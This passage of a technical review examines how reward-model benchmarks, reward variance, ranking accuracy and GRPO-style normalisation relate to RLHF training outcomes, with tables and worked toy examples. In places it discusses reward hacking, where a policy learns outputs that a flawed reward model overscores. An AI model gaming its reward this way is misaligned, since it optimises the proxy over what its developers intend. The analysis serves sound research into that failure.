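Results from another group are also mixed. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports PPO results for several policies trained with existing reward models. For two of the policies, Skywork-Reward-8B produced a slightly higher average over 20 benchmarks than InternLM2-Reward-7B (57.9 versus 57.8, and 49.2 versus 48.1). On coding, however, InternLM2-Reward-7B was better for the first policy (78.6 versus 74.7) and Skywork-Reward-8B for the second (67.5 versus 59.2).

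### RewardBench 2 and the lineage of models

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and Cohere found larger differences when they tested their benchmark *RewardBench 2*, published in June 2025. It contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot. The researchers checked that none overlapped with 20 widely used tests of language models.

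In five of the domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers used programs, other language models and manual checks, depending on the domain, to establish which answers were correct. The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of its score depends on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Few other benchmark tests measure the size of reward gaps, but this one uses a fixed set of answers, so it does not measure reward variance for any policy.

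The researchers first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on seven benchmarks. The outputs came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an openly released model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The reward models' average results across the benchmarks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

They then trained the same policy with PPO using each of 17 reward models. For each reward model, they took the best checkpoint from several training configurations and averaged its results on nine benchmarks. The policy's average before PPO was 54.1. Most of the reward models started from a version of Tülu 3. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tülu 3 but was trained differently afterwards. The preference data came from the Tülu 3 project, the Skywork collection, or both.

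| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base, data including Tülu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu base, deliberately poor (flipped labels) | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

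The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them raised the policy's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The nine reward models in the first row raised it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and their benchmark scores made hardly any difference to the gain. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark.

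The Pearson correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result, calculated from the published results, is 0.72 for all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. The benchmark was useful for ruling out reward models that were unfit for use, but among the other 14, those with higher scores tended to give worse PPO results with this policy.

The researchers conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage of trained models as the policy. But they tested only one policy. A stronger test would be to also train a Llama Instruct policy and check whether the Llama-based reward models then outperform the others.

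### Possible explanations for the lineage effect

*RewardBench 2* cites Razin and colleagues on reward variance but doesn't report the variance for any of the 17 reward models. It therefore doesn't show whether low variance caused the poor results.

Shared training data cannot be the whole explanation. One Llama-based reward model was trained on the Tülu preferences alone, with the same learning rate and number of epochs as two Tülu-based ones. The policy trained with it reached 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 with the other two. Data also seems to matter, since the Tülu-based reward models trained only on Skywork did worse too. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in prompts, but the Tülu data also includes outputs from Tülu 3 8B SFT itself, so the Skywork-only models lacked both the familiar prompts and training on the policy's own outputs. In the main experiment by Razin and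 colleagues, training on the policy's own outputs raised both variance and on-policy accuracy.

Low on-policy accuracy at the start of training probably does not explain the PPO results of the Llama-based reward models. Best-of-16 sampling used outputs from the same policy that PPO started from, and these models were the best at choosing among them. This evidence is not conclusive, because the benchmark questions differed from the PPO prompts. Low accuracy is a more plausible explanation for the Skywork-only reward models, whose best-of-16 results were worse than those of eight of the nine models in the first row.

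A reward model that ranks outputs well but scores them too close together would be expected to give good results in best-of-16 sampling but little progress in PPO. Reward hacking could produce the same pattern. The Llama-based models may have scored the initial outputs accurately but become unreliable as the policy changed. Because the researchers took the best checkpoint of each run, a later collapse would look much like a lack of progress. Measuring reward variance under the initial policy and tracking the proxy reward during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

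A difference in reward scale is a less likely explanation for the gap. Without normalisation, halving all scores has the same effect on the objective's optimum as doubling the KL coefficient, so a lower coefficient should offset a smaller reward scale. The researchers reran PPO for the mismatched reward models with a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained.

The paper also reports that reward models give slightly higher rewards to outputs from their own base model or related models. A constant bonus for all of a policy's outputs would not matter, because it cancels out in the advantage. But a Llama-based reward model might favour the Tülu outputs that most resemble Llama's style, and so push the policy towards that style instead of better answers. The researchers did not test whether this happens.

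### What one ranking for all policies can do

Leaderboards usually give each reward model one score and one rank. For policy-gradient training, developers can use this ranking to avoid very poor reward models, but not to choose which good one suits their policy. Another benchmark would not have helped in the Tülu experiment, since the three Llama-based reward models also had the top three scores on the original RewardBench, on RM-Bench and on the part of PPE that tests correctness. A leaderboard can mislead even when the policy stays the same, as Lai and colleagues found with two reward models of nearly equal accuracy.

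*RewardBench 2* recommends that developers train their own reward model instead of using a high-ranking one directly. They would use the high-ranking model's data and training method but start from a model in the same lineage as the policy. This advice is sensible, although it requires an extra training run and is based on results for a single policy.

A single ranking of reward models may be enough for best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is the best choice for every policy. The correlation of 0.87 suggests that benchmark accuracy is also a good guide to imperfect reward models, but the best of these can still depend on the policy. In the theorem's construction, a policy that produces $y_1$ 20% of the time includes it in 97% of groups of 16 samples. Selecting with reward model 1 then returns $y_1$, while reward model 2 gives all the outputs the same score, so the choice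 is random. For the other group of policies, the two reward models switch roles.

The correlation of 0.87 also comes from one policy, which the researchers chose partly because it was weak. They had tried stronger models, but more of those models' 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had less to distinguish.

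## Which scoring errors matter, and how variance can collapse during training

Ranking accuracy penalizes every misranked pair of outputs equally. In policy-gradient training, some wrong scores hardly change the policy, others slow or misdirect its learning, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts scoring errors by their effect on the ground-truth reward. It also shows that reward variance can start high and then almost vanish during training, which limits how much a measurement taken beforehand can predict.

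The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and training without a KL penalty. Each output has a fixed feature vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the policy's parameters. If the vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the policy is tabular.

### Errors that hardly matter

In a tabular policy, an output's logit changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. The logit therefore rises if the output scores above the policy's average and falls if it scores below.

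The average score never decreases during this kind of training, because its rate of change is the squared norm of the gradient. An output that scores below the initial average therefore stays below the average, and its logit keeps falling. If a reward model gives a poor output −0.4 instead of −0.9, and the policy's average is 0, the error makes little difference because training pushes the output down either way. A score below the average does matter for an output with the highest ground-truth reward, because training then pushes down the output the policy most needs to learn.

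The other harmless error is a wrong score for an output that the policy rarely produces, because the rate of change is proportional to the output's probability. The paper proves that two reward functions that differ only on improbable outputs lead to nearly the same policy for a limited time. If the scores differ by at most 1, the theorem can guarantee that two trained tabular policies differ by at most one percentage point in the probability they give to any set of outputs. This guarantee holds for one unit of training time if the wrongly scored outputs have a total probability below about one in a million. For two units, their total probability must be below about four in 100 billion. In long training, a rare output with a very high score can become common, so an error that is harmless at first may later cause reward hacking.

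### How a mediocre output can stall training

More surprisingly, a wrong score can speed up training. In one of the paper's experiments, the policy has five possible outputs. The best has a ground-truth reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the other three have −1. Initially, the policy produces the best output 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% of the time and each bad one 15% of the time, so the average reward is 0.

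If the policy trains on the ground truth, the best output has a larger advantage than the mediocre one (1 compared with 0.8). But the mediocre output is ten times as probable, so its logit rises eight times as fast (0.40 compared with 0.05). Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes less probable.

The proxy reward in this experiment matches the ground truth except that it gives the mediocre output −1. The policy's average score is now −0.9, and only the best output scores above that average. The best output's probability rises from the start.

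The table shows how both runs develop, based on a numerical solution of the training equations. The reward variance in each row is the variance of the reward used for training.

| Time | Trained on ground truth: probability of best output | Average ground-truth reward | Reward variance | Trained on proxy: probability of best output | Average ground-truth reward | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
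| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.015 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.018 |

The policy reaches an average ground-truth reward of 0.9 after about 17 units of time when trained with the proxy, and after about 34,000 when trained with the ground truth. In the ground-truth run, the probability of the best output falls to about 0.0002 before slowly recovering, while the mediocre output takes up nearly all the probability. Almost every sample then receives a reward of 0.8, so the advantages are close to zero and the gradient nearly disappears.

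The error helps only if training lasts long enough. Training on the proxy initially lowers the ground-truth reward slightly, because some of the probability that the mediocre output loses goes to the bad outputs. Training on the ground truth gives a higher ground-truth reward until about time 12. A developer who planned a short run, or who was satisfied with a reward of 0.6, would be better off with the correct scores.

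### What the theorem guarantees

The paper proves that such a delay can be arbitrarily long. Let $\pi_0(y^*)$ be the initial probability of the best output. Let $t_{\mathrm{G}}$ and $t_{\mathrm{P}}$ be the times that training on the ground truth and on the proxy take to bring the average ground-truth reward within a chosen distance of the maximum, a distance small enough to rule out settling for the mediocre output. Then

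$$t_{\mathrm{G}} \ge C_1\,\pi_0(y^*)^{-14/13}, \qquad t_{\mathrm{P}} \le C_2\,\pi_0(y^*)^{-1},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the rewards and the chosen distance. As the best output becomes rarer, the lower bound for the ground truth grows faster than the upper bound for the proxy, so the gap between them eventually exceeds any given length of time.

The proof follows the example. The best output keeps losing probability until the mediocre one has all but a tiny share, of order $\pi_0(y^*)^{14/13}$. The gradient norm is at most a constant times this share, so the policy takes time of at least order $\pi_0(y^*)^{-14/13}$ to move away from the mediocre output.

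The two exponents differ by only 1/13, so making the best output a thousand times rarer multiplies the ratio of the two bounds by only 1.7. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target of 0.9, $C_1$ is about 0.0002 and $C_2$ about 200, so the theorem guarantees a delay only if the best output's initial probability is below about $10^{-78}$. A specific 260-token answer can have a probability that low even if the policy gives each of its tokens a probability of 50%.

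The theorem's conditions are also strict. With these rewards, the bad outputs must have a total initial probability between 4% and 8%, and the best output must have an initial probability below about one in a million. The policy must therefore start with more than 90% of its probability on the mediocre output. The five-output example does not meet these conditions, but it is still delayed by a factor of about 2,000. Stalling therefore occurs under much broader conditions than the theorem requires. The theorem mainly shows that the delay has no fixed limit.

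### Why initial variance is not enough

Razin and colleagues showed that low initial variance makes policy-gradient training slow. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that the helpful proxy has lower initial variance than the ground truth throughout the theorem's setting, so it does not help by raising the initial variance. In the example, the variance is 0.82 for the ground truth and 0.19 for the proxy, so a developer who chose the reward with the higher variance would pick the one that takes 2,000 times as long.

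The earlier theorem gives only a minimum training time, so this result is consistent with it. High initial variance makes fast progress possible at the start, and the ground-truth run improves quickly, from 0 to 0.60 in five units of time. But most of that variance comes from the gap between the mediocre output and the bad ones. Once the policy has learned to avoid the bad outputs, the only gap left is between rewards of 0.8 and 1, and the better output has become too rare to add much variance. Under the proxy, the variance rises from 0.19 to a peak of 1 when the best output reaches a probability of 50%, and falls only as that output becomes more likely still.

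Initial variance alone is therefore not enough to rank reward models, even when their scores share a scale and no output with a low ground-truth reward gets a high score. How much the policy improves depends on how much variance remains between the outputs it will produce later, and a sample from the initial policy may contain few of those.

Measuring the variance during training would show that it had collapsed, but not why. At time 100, the two runs have almost the same variance, 0.015 and 0.018, although one is stuck and the other has nearly finished. The average reward distinguishes them here, but only if we know that a reward of 1 is possible.

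Variance also collapses during language-model training. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, tracked rewards while an agent learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. As the agent improved, fewer prompts were hard for it, but the variance within prompts fell towards the end of training. Rewards were nearly uniform on more and more prompts, so those prompts contributed little to the updates. The experiment used a reward for the task itself, not a reward model trained on human preferences, so it shows that the collapse happens in practice but doesn't measure how often it happens in RLHF.

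*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends watching the standard deviation of the rewards and the share of prompts whose rewards have no variance. It warns against treating a flat loss as a sign that the policy has stopped learning. Both measures are useful for detecting a weak signal, but the two runs in the example would look alike on them at time 100.

### Two harmful errors

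The best-known harmful error is scoring an output with a low ground-truth reward above the best output. The policy then learns to produce the bad output, which is known as reward hacking.

A smaller error can also do damage. Suppose the reward model scores a bad output above the policy's average reward but below the best output, and the policy is more likely to produce the bad output than the best one. The reward model ranks these two outputs correctly, and with enough training the policy may still learn to prefer the best one. Until then, it can stall on the bad output, as it did on the mediocre one in the example. The paper proves this by exchanging the roles of the two reward functions in the stalling theorem.

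The researchers tested this on instruction-following tasks. They added the same two requirements, such as starting with a verb or including exactly 13 numbers, to every prompt in a data set and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, while the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. If the policy initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could make it learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. If the policy initially met both about equally often, both rewards usually worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

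Partial credit normally gives a higher initial variance than an all-or-nothing reward. If a policy meets one requirement half the time and the other 2% of the time, independently, the variance is 0.067 with partial credit and 0.010 with the all-or-nothing reward. The policy may still stall on the partial-credit reward, even though its initial variance is nearly seven times as high.

However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. With it, Qwen3-1.7B learned both of the unequal requirements in only about half the runs and neither in the other half. Success depended on whether the policy produced enough fully correct outputs early on. The researchers also found pairs of requirements that the policy learned only when the reward gave partial credit. They tried several pairs for each policy and reported those they considered representative, so the experiment shows that stalling can happen in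 language models but not how common it is.

### When outputs resemble one another

Whether an error helps or harms also depends on how learning about one output affects the others. In the theory, the inner product of two outputs' feature vectors measures this effect. A positive value means that raising one output's logit also raises the other's.

If the vectors of the best and the mediocre output have a negative inner product, the stall lasts even longer, and for some initial policies the average reward never rises above that of the mediocre output. If the inner product is positive and large enough, learning to produce the mediocre output helps the policy learn to produce the best one, and the stall need not occur. A low score for the mediocre output can then be harmful, because training the policy away from that output also trains it away from the best one. The paper proves that in some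 such cases the policy never comes close to the maximum reward. The proof applies only if the reward model scores the mediocre output strictly below the bad ones.

In practice, a mediocre answer and an excellent one to the same question probably have much in common, such as their language, topic and most of their facts. The theory therefore gives no general reason to lower the scores of mediocre answers. It explains why counting errors is a poor way to judge their effect, but a developer cannot easily tell which errors are helpful in a real language model.

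### Harm-aware accuracy

The researchers used the classification to modify ranking accuracy. For a pair with preferred output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$, ordinary accuracy requires $r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_l) < r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_w)$. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts the pair as correct if

$$r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_l) < \max\big\{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_w),\; \bar r(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the initial policy's outputs for that prompt, estimated from ten samples. It thus forgives a misranked pair if the rejected output scores below this average. It can never be lower than ordinary accuracy on the same pairs.

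The four-output example from earlier shows the difference. Model B's only mistake is to score output 1 at 0 and the better output 2 at −0.5. For the original policy, B's average score is −0.05. Output 1 scores above that, so training initially makes it more probable, and the pair still counts as an error. B's harm-aware accuracy is 83%, the same as its ordinary accuracy. For the stronger policy, which mostly produces outputs 3 and 4, the average score is 0.625. Outputs 1 and 2 both score well below that and lose probability, so their order hardly matters. B's harm-aware accuracy rises to 100%, although none of its scores have changed.

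Harm-aware accuracy can count harmful errors as correct. If the preferred output is the best one available and both outputs score below the average, training will teach the policy to avoid its best answer, but the metric still counts the pair as correct. The metric also depends on how the policy's outputs compare with those in the test set. A reward model that prefers the policy's own outputs to everything in the test set would get 100%, however it ranks the test outputs.

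Another variant gives more weight to pairs that the policy is likely to produce, based on the argument that errors on improbable outputs are harmless. This weighting did not consistently help.

### A test with 13 reward models

To compare the metrics, the researchers trained four policies with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO and prompts from UltraFeedback. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 156 runs. Each run made two passes over 9,808 prompts, with four outputs sampled per prompt. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth and measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts.

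They compared the metrics by Spearman correlation with the gain in ground-truth reward and by *regret*. Regret is the percentage of the largest possible gain that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. The table gives both, calculated from the published gains. Those gains are rounded, so the second decimal of some correlations is uncertain. The last column uses ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 answers relabelled by ArmoRM.

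| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Regret, ordinary | Regret, harm-aware | Correlation, RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% | 0.18 |

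Harm-aware accuracy was clearly a better predictor for the two Llama policies, but it made almost no difference to the correlation for the other two. It could hardly affect the correlation for Qwen3-1.7B-Base because it raised the reward models' accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Test outputs rarely scored below the average of this base model's own outputs, so few ranking errors could be excused.

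The improvement in regret also depends on a single reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Harm-aware accuracy ranked it first for both Llama policies, where it produced the largest gains, and for OLMo-2-1B-SFT, where its gains ranked eleventh out of 13. With only 13 reward models, none of the correlations on the training prompts is clearly different from zero.

For all four policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. The correlation of −0.89 for OLMo-2-1B-SFT is too strong to attribute to chance alone. It resembles the negative correlation with PPO results that *RewardBench 2* found among the better reward models. ArmoRM relabelled the answers, so disagreement over which answers are better cannot explain the result. The researchers attribute it to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and those used in training.

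Neither kind of accuracy predicted the worst failures. InternLM2-1.8B had the sixth-highest ordinary accuracy, 82.8%, but training with it lowered the ground-truth reward by 1.9 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and by 1.0 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while every other reward model raised it. A GPT model compared answers from the trained and initial Llama policies, and rated the trained policy's answer better in only 0.9% of cases. Yet InternLM2-1.8B was the best reward model for OLMo-2-1B-SFT. A rank correlation treats a collapse like Llama's the same as any other last place, so it understates the harm of failing to predict one.

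### How far the result depends on the ground truth

The researchers repeated the test for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a different ground truth, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and added ArmoRM to the reward models under test. They report a similar advantage for harm-aware accuracy. But the correlations, calculated from the published results, are 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, whereas no correlation in the main test reached 0.4.

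The correlations are probably higher partly because five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the new ground truth. Those five produced the five largest gains. Without them, the correlations are 0.50 and 0.67, still higher than in the main test but based on only eight reward models. The finding that accuracy predicts poorly may therefore be partly due to using ArmoRM as the ground truth, but the test cannot show whether ArmoRM or the new ground truth is closer to human judgement.

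The results are also mixed when a GPT model judges the trained policies by their win rate against the initial policy. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the correlation with win rate is about 0 for ordinary accuracy and 0.55 for harm-aware accuracy. For the other three policies, the two correlations differ by less than 0.05. These win rates come from one training run per combination instead of three.

The study did not test reward variance as a predictor or report it for any of the 52 combinations of policy and reward model. The researchers also normalised the rewards in each training batch by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which removed differences in overall scale between the reward models. The largest published comparison of this kind therefore does not show whether variance would have predicted the gains better than either form of accuracy.

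## What normalising rewards does to the effect of variance

Developers can raise a reward model's variance simply by multiplying all its scores by a constant. If that were enough to speed up training, low variance would be easy to fix. Some algorithms also rescale the rewards, and GRPO does so separately for each prompt. The effect of variance therefore depends on what the algorithm does with the scores before it updates the policy.

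### Multiplying every score by a constant

If a developer multiplies every score by $c$, the training objective for a prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[c\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}] - \frac{\lambda}{c}\, \mathrm{KL}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary objective with a KL coefficient of $\lambda/c$. The factor in front multiplies the gradient by $c$ but does not change which policy is best. In plain gradient ascent, multiplying the scores by ten is therefore the same as dividing the KL coefficient by ten and multiplying the learning rate by ten.

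The Adam optimiser largely cancels the change in learning rate. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient is ten times as long, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold and the step stays the same, apart from the effect of a small constant added to the denominator. So with Adam, larger scores mainly have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.

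Razin and colleagues found in preliminary runs that rescaling the rewards did not change the trends in their main experiment. They suggest that when the true gradient is tiny, its estimate from samples may be mostly noise, which larger rewards amplify. But they trained with Adam, so rescaling should have made little difference even without noise. Under Adam, rescaling the rewards is nearly equivalent to changing the KL coefficient, which they report also had no noticeable effect on the trends.

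The four-output example supports only part of the noise explanation. With a single sampled output and an exact baseline, the squared length of the expected gradient is about 40% of the variance of the gradient estimate under model B, but only 1.7% under model A. A would therefore need about 24 times as many samples as B to give an equally reliable direction. Almost all of A's noise comes from output 4, which appears once in a thousand samples and then causes a large update. Rescaling the scores changes neither percentage. Multiplying A's scores by a constant therefore does not make the direction more or less reliable. Low reward variance alone does not make the estimate noisy either, since dividing all of B's scores by 100 would still leave its figure at 40%.

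In the main experiment, Adam should also have compensated for a gradient that was small on every prompt, so the perfectly accurate, low-variance artificial model probably trained the policy slowly for two other reasons. Half of its prompts contributed almost nothing to each batch. Its score gaps were also typically less than half as large as those of the reward model trained only on the policy's own outputs, which made the KL penalty stronger relative to them.

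### How GRPO removes the scale

GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and scores each of them. It subtracts the group's average score $\bar r$ from every score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result, $\hat A_i$, takes the place of the ordinary advantage in the update.

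*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems built on language models, works out the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged, and the squared advantages add up to $G-1$ unless all the scores in the group are equal. For example, if seven of eight outputs have the same score and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the gap is 0.001 or 1.

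*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. The update then depends only on which output scores higher, which is the same information that on-policy ranking accuracy uses. A perfectly accurate reward model therefore gives the same updates as the ground truth, however close together its scores are. So the accurate reward models in the theorem by Razin and colleagues are slow only if the algorithm preserves the size of the gaps between scores.

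Yang and colleagues increased the reward variance before each update and reported faster training than with ordinary GRPO. If an algorithm still divides by the standard deviation afterwards, the extra variance cancels out, and any benefit must come from the new relative gaps between rewards. In the earlier example, scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3 have normalised advantages of about 0.93, 0.46, 0 and −1.39 before the adjustment, and about 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87 after it.

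### The four-output example after normalisation

Without division, the ground-truth reward initially rises 3.6 times as fast under model B as under the perfectly accurate model A. The table gives the initial rates after three kinds of division. Figures are comparable only within a row.

| Scores divided by | Model A | Model B | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over all the policy's outputs | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.126 |
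| Standard deviation over outputs 1 to 3, in groups without output 4 | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.127 |
| Standard deviation in groups of two | 0.068 | 0.002 | 0.068 |

Dividing rewards by each model's overall standard deviation reverses the order, making A about three times as fast as B. A still falls well short of the ground truth because the rare output 4 accounts for most of A's standard deviation of 0.032.

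GRPO computes the standard deviation from the sampled group, and 99% of groups of eight do not contain output 4. A's scores for the other three outputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.008, so dividing by it widens the gaps between them much more. These scores equal 0.02 times the ground-truth rewards plus 0.01, so after normalisation they are identical to the normalised ground truth. A is 12 times as fast as B in groups of eight and 29 times as fast in groups of two.

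This toy calculation favours A because A makes no errors. A real reward model that scores three outputs 0.01 apart could easily rank them in the wrong order, and GRPO would then magnify the error.

### The GRPO runs of Razin and colleagues

Razin and colleagues repeated their test of four public reward models using GRPO, apparently again with two sampled outputs per prompt. If so, the size of the gap between the two outputs' scores could not directly affect the updates. The table compares the results with those from RLOO, which does not normalise the gaps. The last three columns give Spearman correlations under GRPO, calculated from the published results.

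| Policy | Reward variance | Ground-truth gain, GRPO | Change from RLOO | Variance and ground-truth gain | On-policy accuracy and ground-truth gain | Variance and proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.41–0.55 | 0.067–0.131 | −55% to −26% | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.50–0.64 | 0.274–0.290 | −14% to +4% | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.26–0.34 | 0.139–0.159 | +28% to +43% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

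The Instruct policy, which had the lowest reward variance, was the only one that improved more with GRPO under all four reward models. This would be expected if dividing by the standard deviation compensates for low variance. But variance cannot be the only reason for the differences, because the other two policies had similar variances, yet GRPO roughly halved some of Pythia's gains and hardly changed most of Llama's.

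Reward variance still predicted the proxy gain well under GRPO, which is surprising if the algorithm discarded the size of the gaps. A reward model with a wider spread also records a larger gain for the same improvement, but this could explain only part of the result. For any one policy, the four reward models' typical spreads differed by at most 17%, while the largest proxy gain was about twice the smallest. RM-Gemma-2B's score may have been easier to raise, for instance because the model rewards some feature that is quick to learn. The same could be true of the RLOO runs, where the correlation looked like evidence for the effect of variance.

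These runs did not include the six reward models from the main experiment. A GRPO run with the artificial model would have been the most informative test, because dividing by each group's standard deviation would almost completely undo the compression of that model's scores on half the prompts. If the theory is right, the artificial model should then train a policy about as well as the ground truth does. So the strongest experimental result against judging reward models by accuracy alone comes from an algorithm that does not normalise rewards within each group.

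### Small gaps that are mostly noise

A learned reward model's scores contain errors, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them along with the real differences. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that this division gives more weight to prompts with low variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) extends the argument to learned reward models. It treats each score as the true quality of the output plus noise with variance $\tau^2$, so the variance within a group is roughly the variance of the true quality plus $\tau^2$.

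Suppose the noise variance $\tau^2$ is 0.09 for two prompts, and the true quality of the policy's outputs has a variance of 1 for the first prompt and 0.01 for the second. Differences in true quality then account for about 92% of the reward variance for the first prompt, but only 10% for the second. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the formula linking accuracy to noise gives an on-policy accuracy of 91% for the first prompt and 60% for the second. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the squared advantages are about 11 times as large for the first prompt. With that division, both prompts have the same influence on the policy, although the second provides little reliable information.

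The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using a learned Bradley-Terry reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 31.9% before training, 48.7% after ordinary GRPO and 52.6% after GRPO without the division. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, removing the division raised the score from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The researchers made the same change in two variants that also rewarded diverse answers. Across the three methods and three measures of quality, removing the division improved eight of the nine results. A GPT model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so these gains are not direct evidence of what people prefer.

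*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in a system that rewrites search queries and documents. Its reward estimates had a variance of about 0.00001 between outputs that deserved the same reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which raised this variance to 1. Training improved substantially when the group average was still subtracted but the division was dropped.

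Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch removes the reward model's overall scale but leaves each prompt's influence in proportion to its share of the reward variance, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows. *REINFORCE++* (2025), an RLHF algorithm with batch-wide normalisation, reportedly performs robustly across various reward models. The retrieval researchers had less success with it, because differences in difficulty between queries dominated the advantages. Subtracting each group's average before dividing by the batch's standard deviation can avoid this.

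### Right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer and give it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is $p$. Since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, the average squared reward is also $p$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and falls to zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. It therefore measures how difficult the prompt is for the policy, not how well a reward model separates the outputs.

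When rewards mark outputs as correct or incorrect, dividing by the standard deviation $s$ of a group's rewards removes only part of the effect of variance. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ over the correct outputs in a group and the average over the incorrect ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update is $s^2 \Delta$ without the division and $s\Delta$ with it. For the same $\Delta$, the division reduces the influence of a group that is half correct from 5.3 times that of a group that is 5% correct to 2.3 times.

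The division also changes what the algorithm maximises. For exact gradients it turns $\nabla p$ into

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) explains that GRPO thus maximises a rescaled success probability. The rescaling doesn't change the best possible policy, which succeeds on every prompt, but it makes a gain from 1% to 2% count about four times as much as a gain from 50% to 51%.

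*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang et al., 2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can make training more efficient. It proves that the curvature of a prompt's average reward, meaning how quickly its gradient changes, is at most a constant times the reward variance. Training can therefore safely take larger steps on prompts with low variance, and the division makes those steps larger. The proof assumes exact gradients and one correct answer per prompt.

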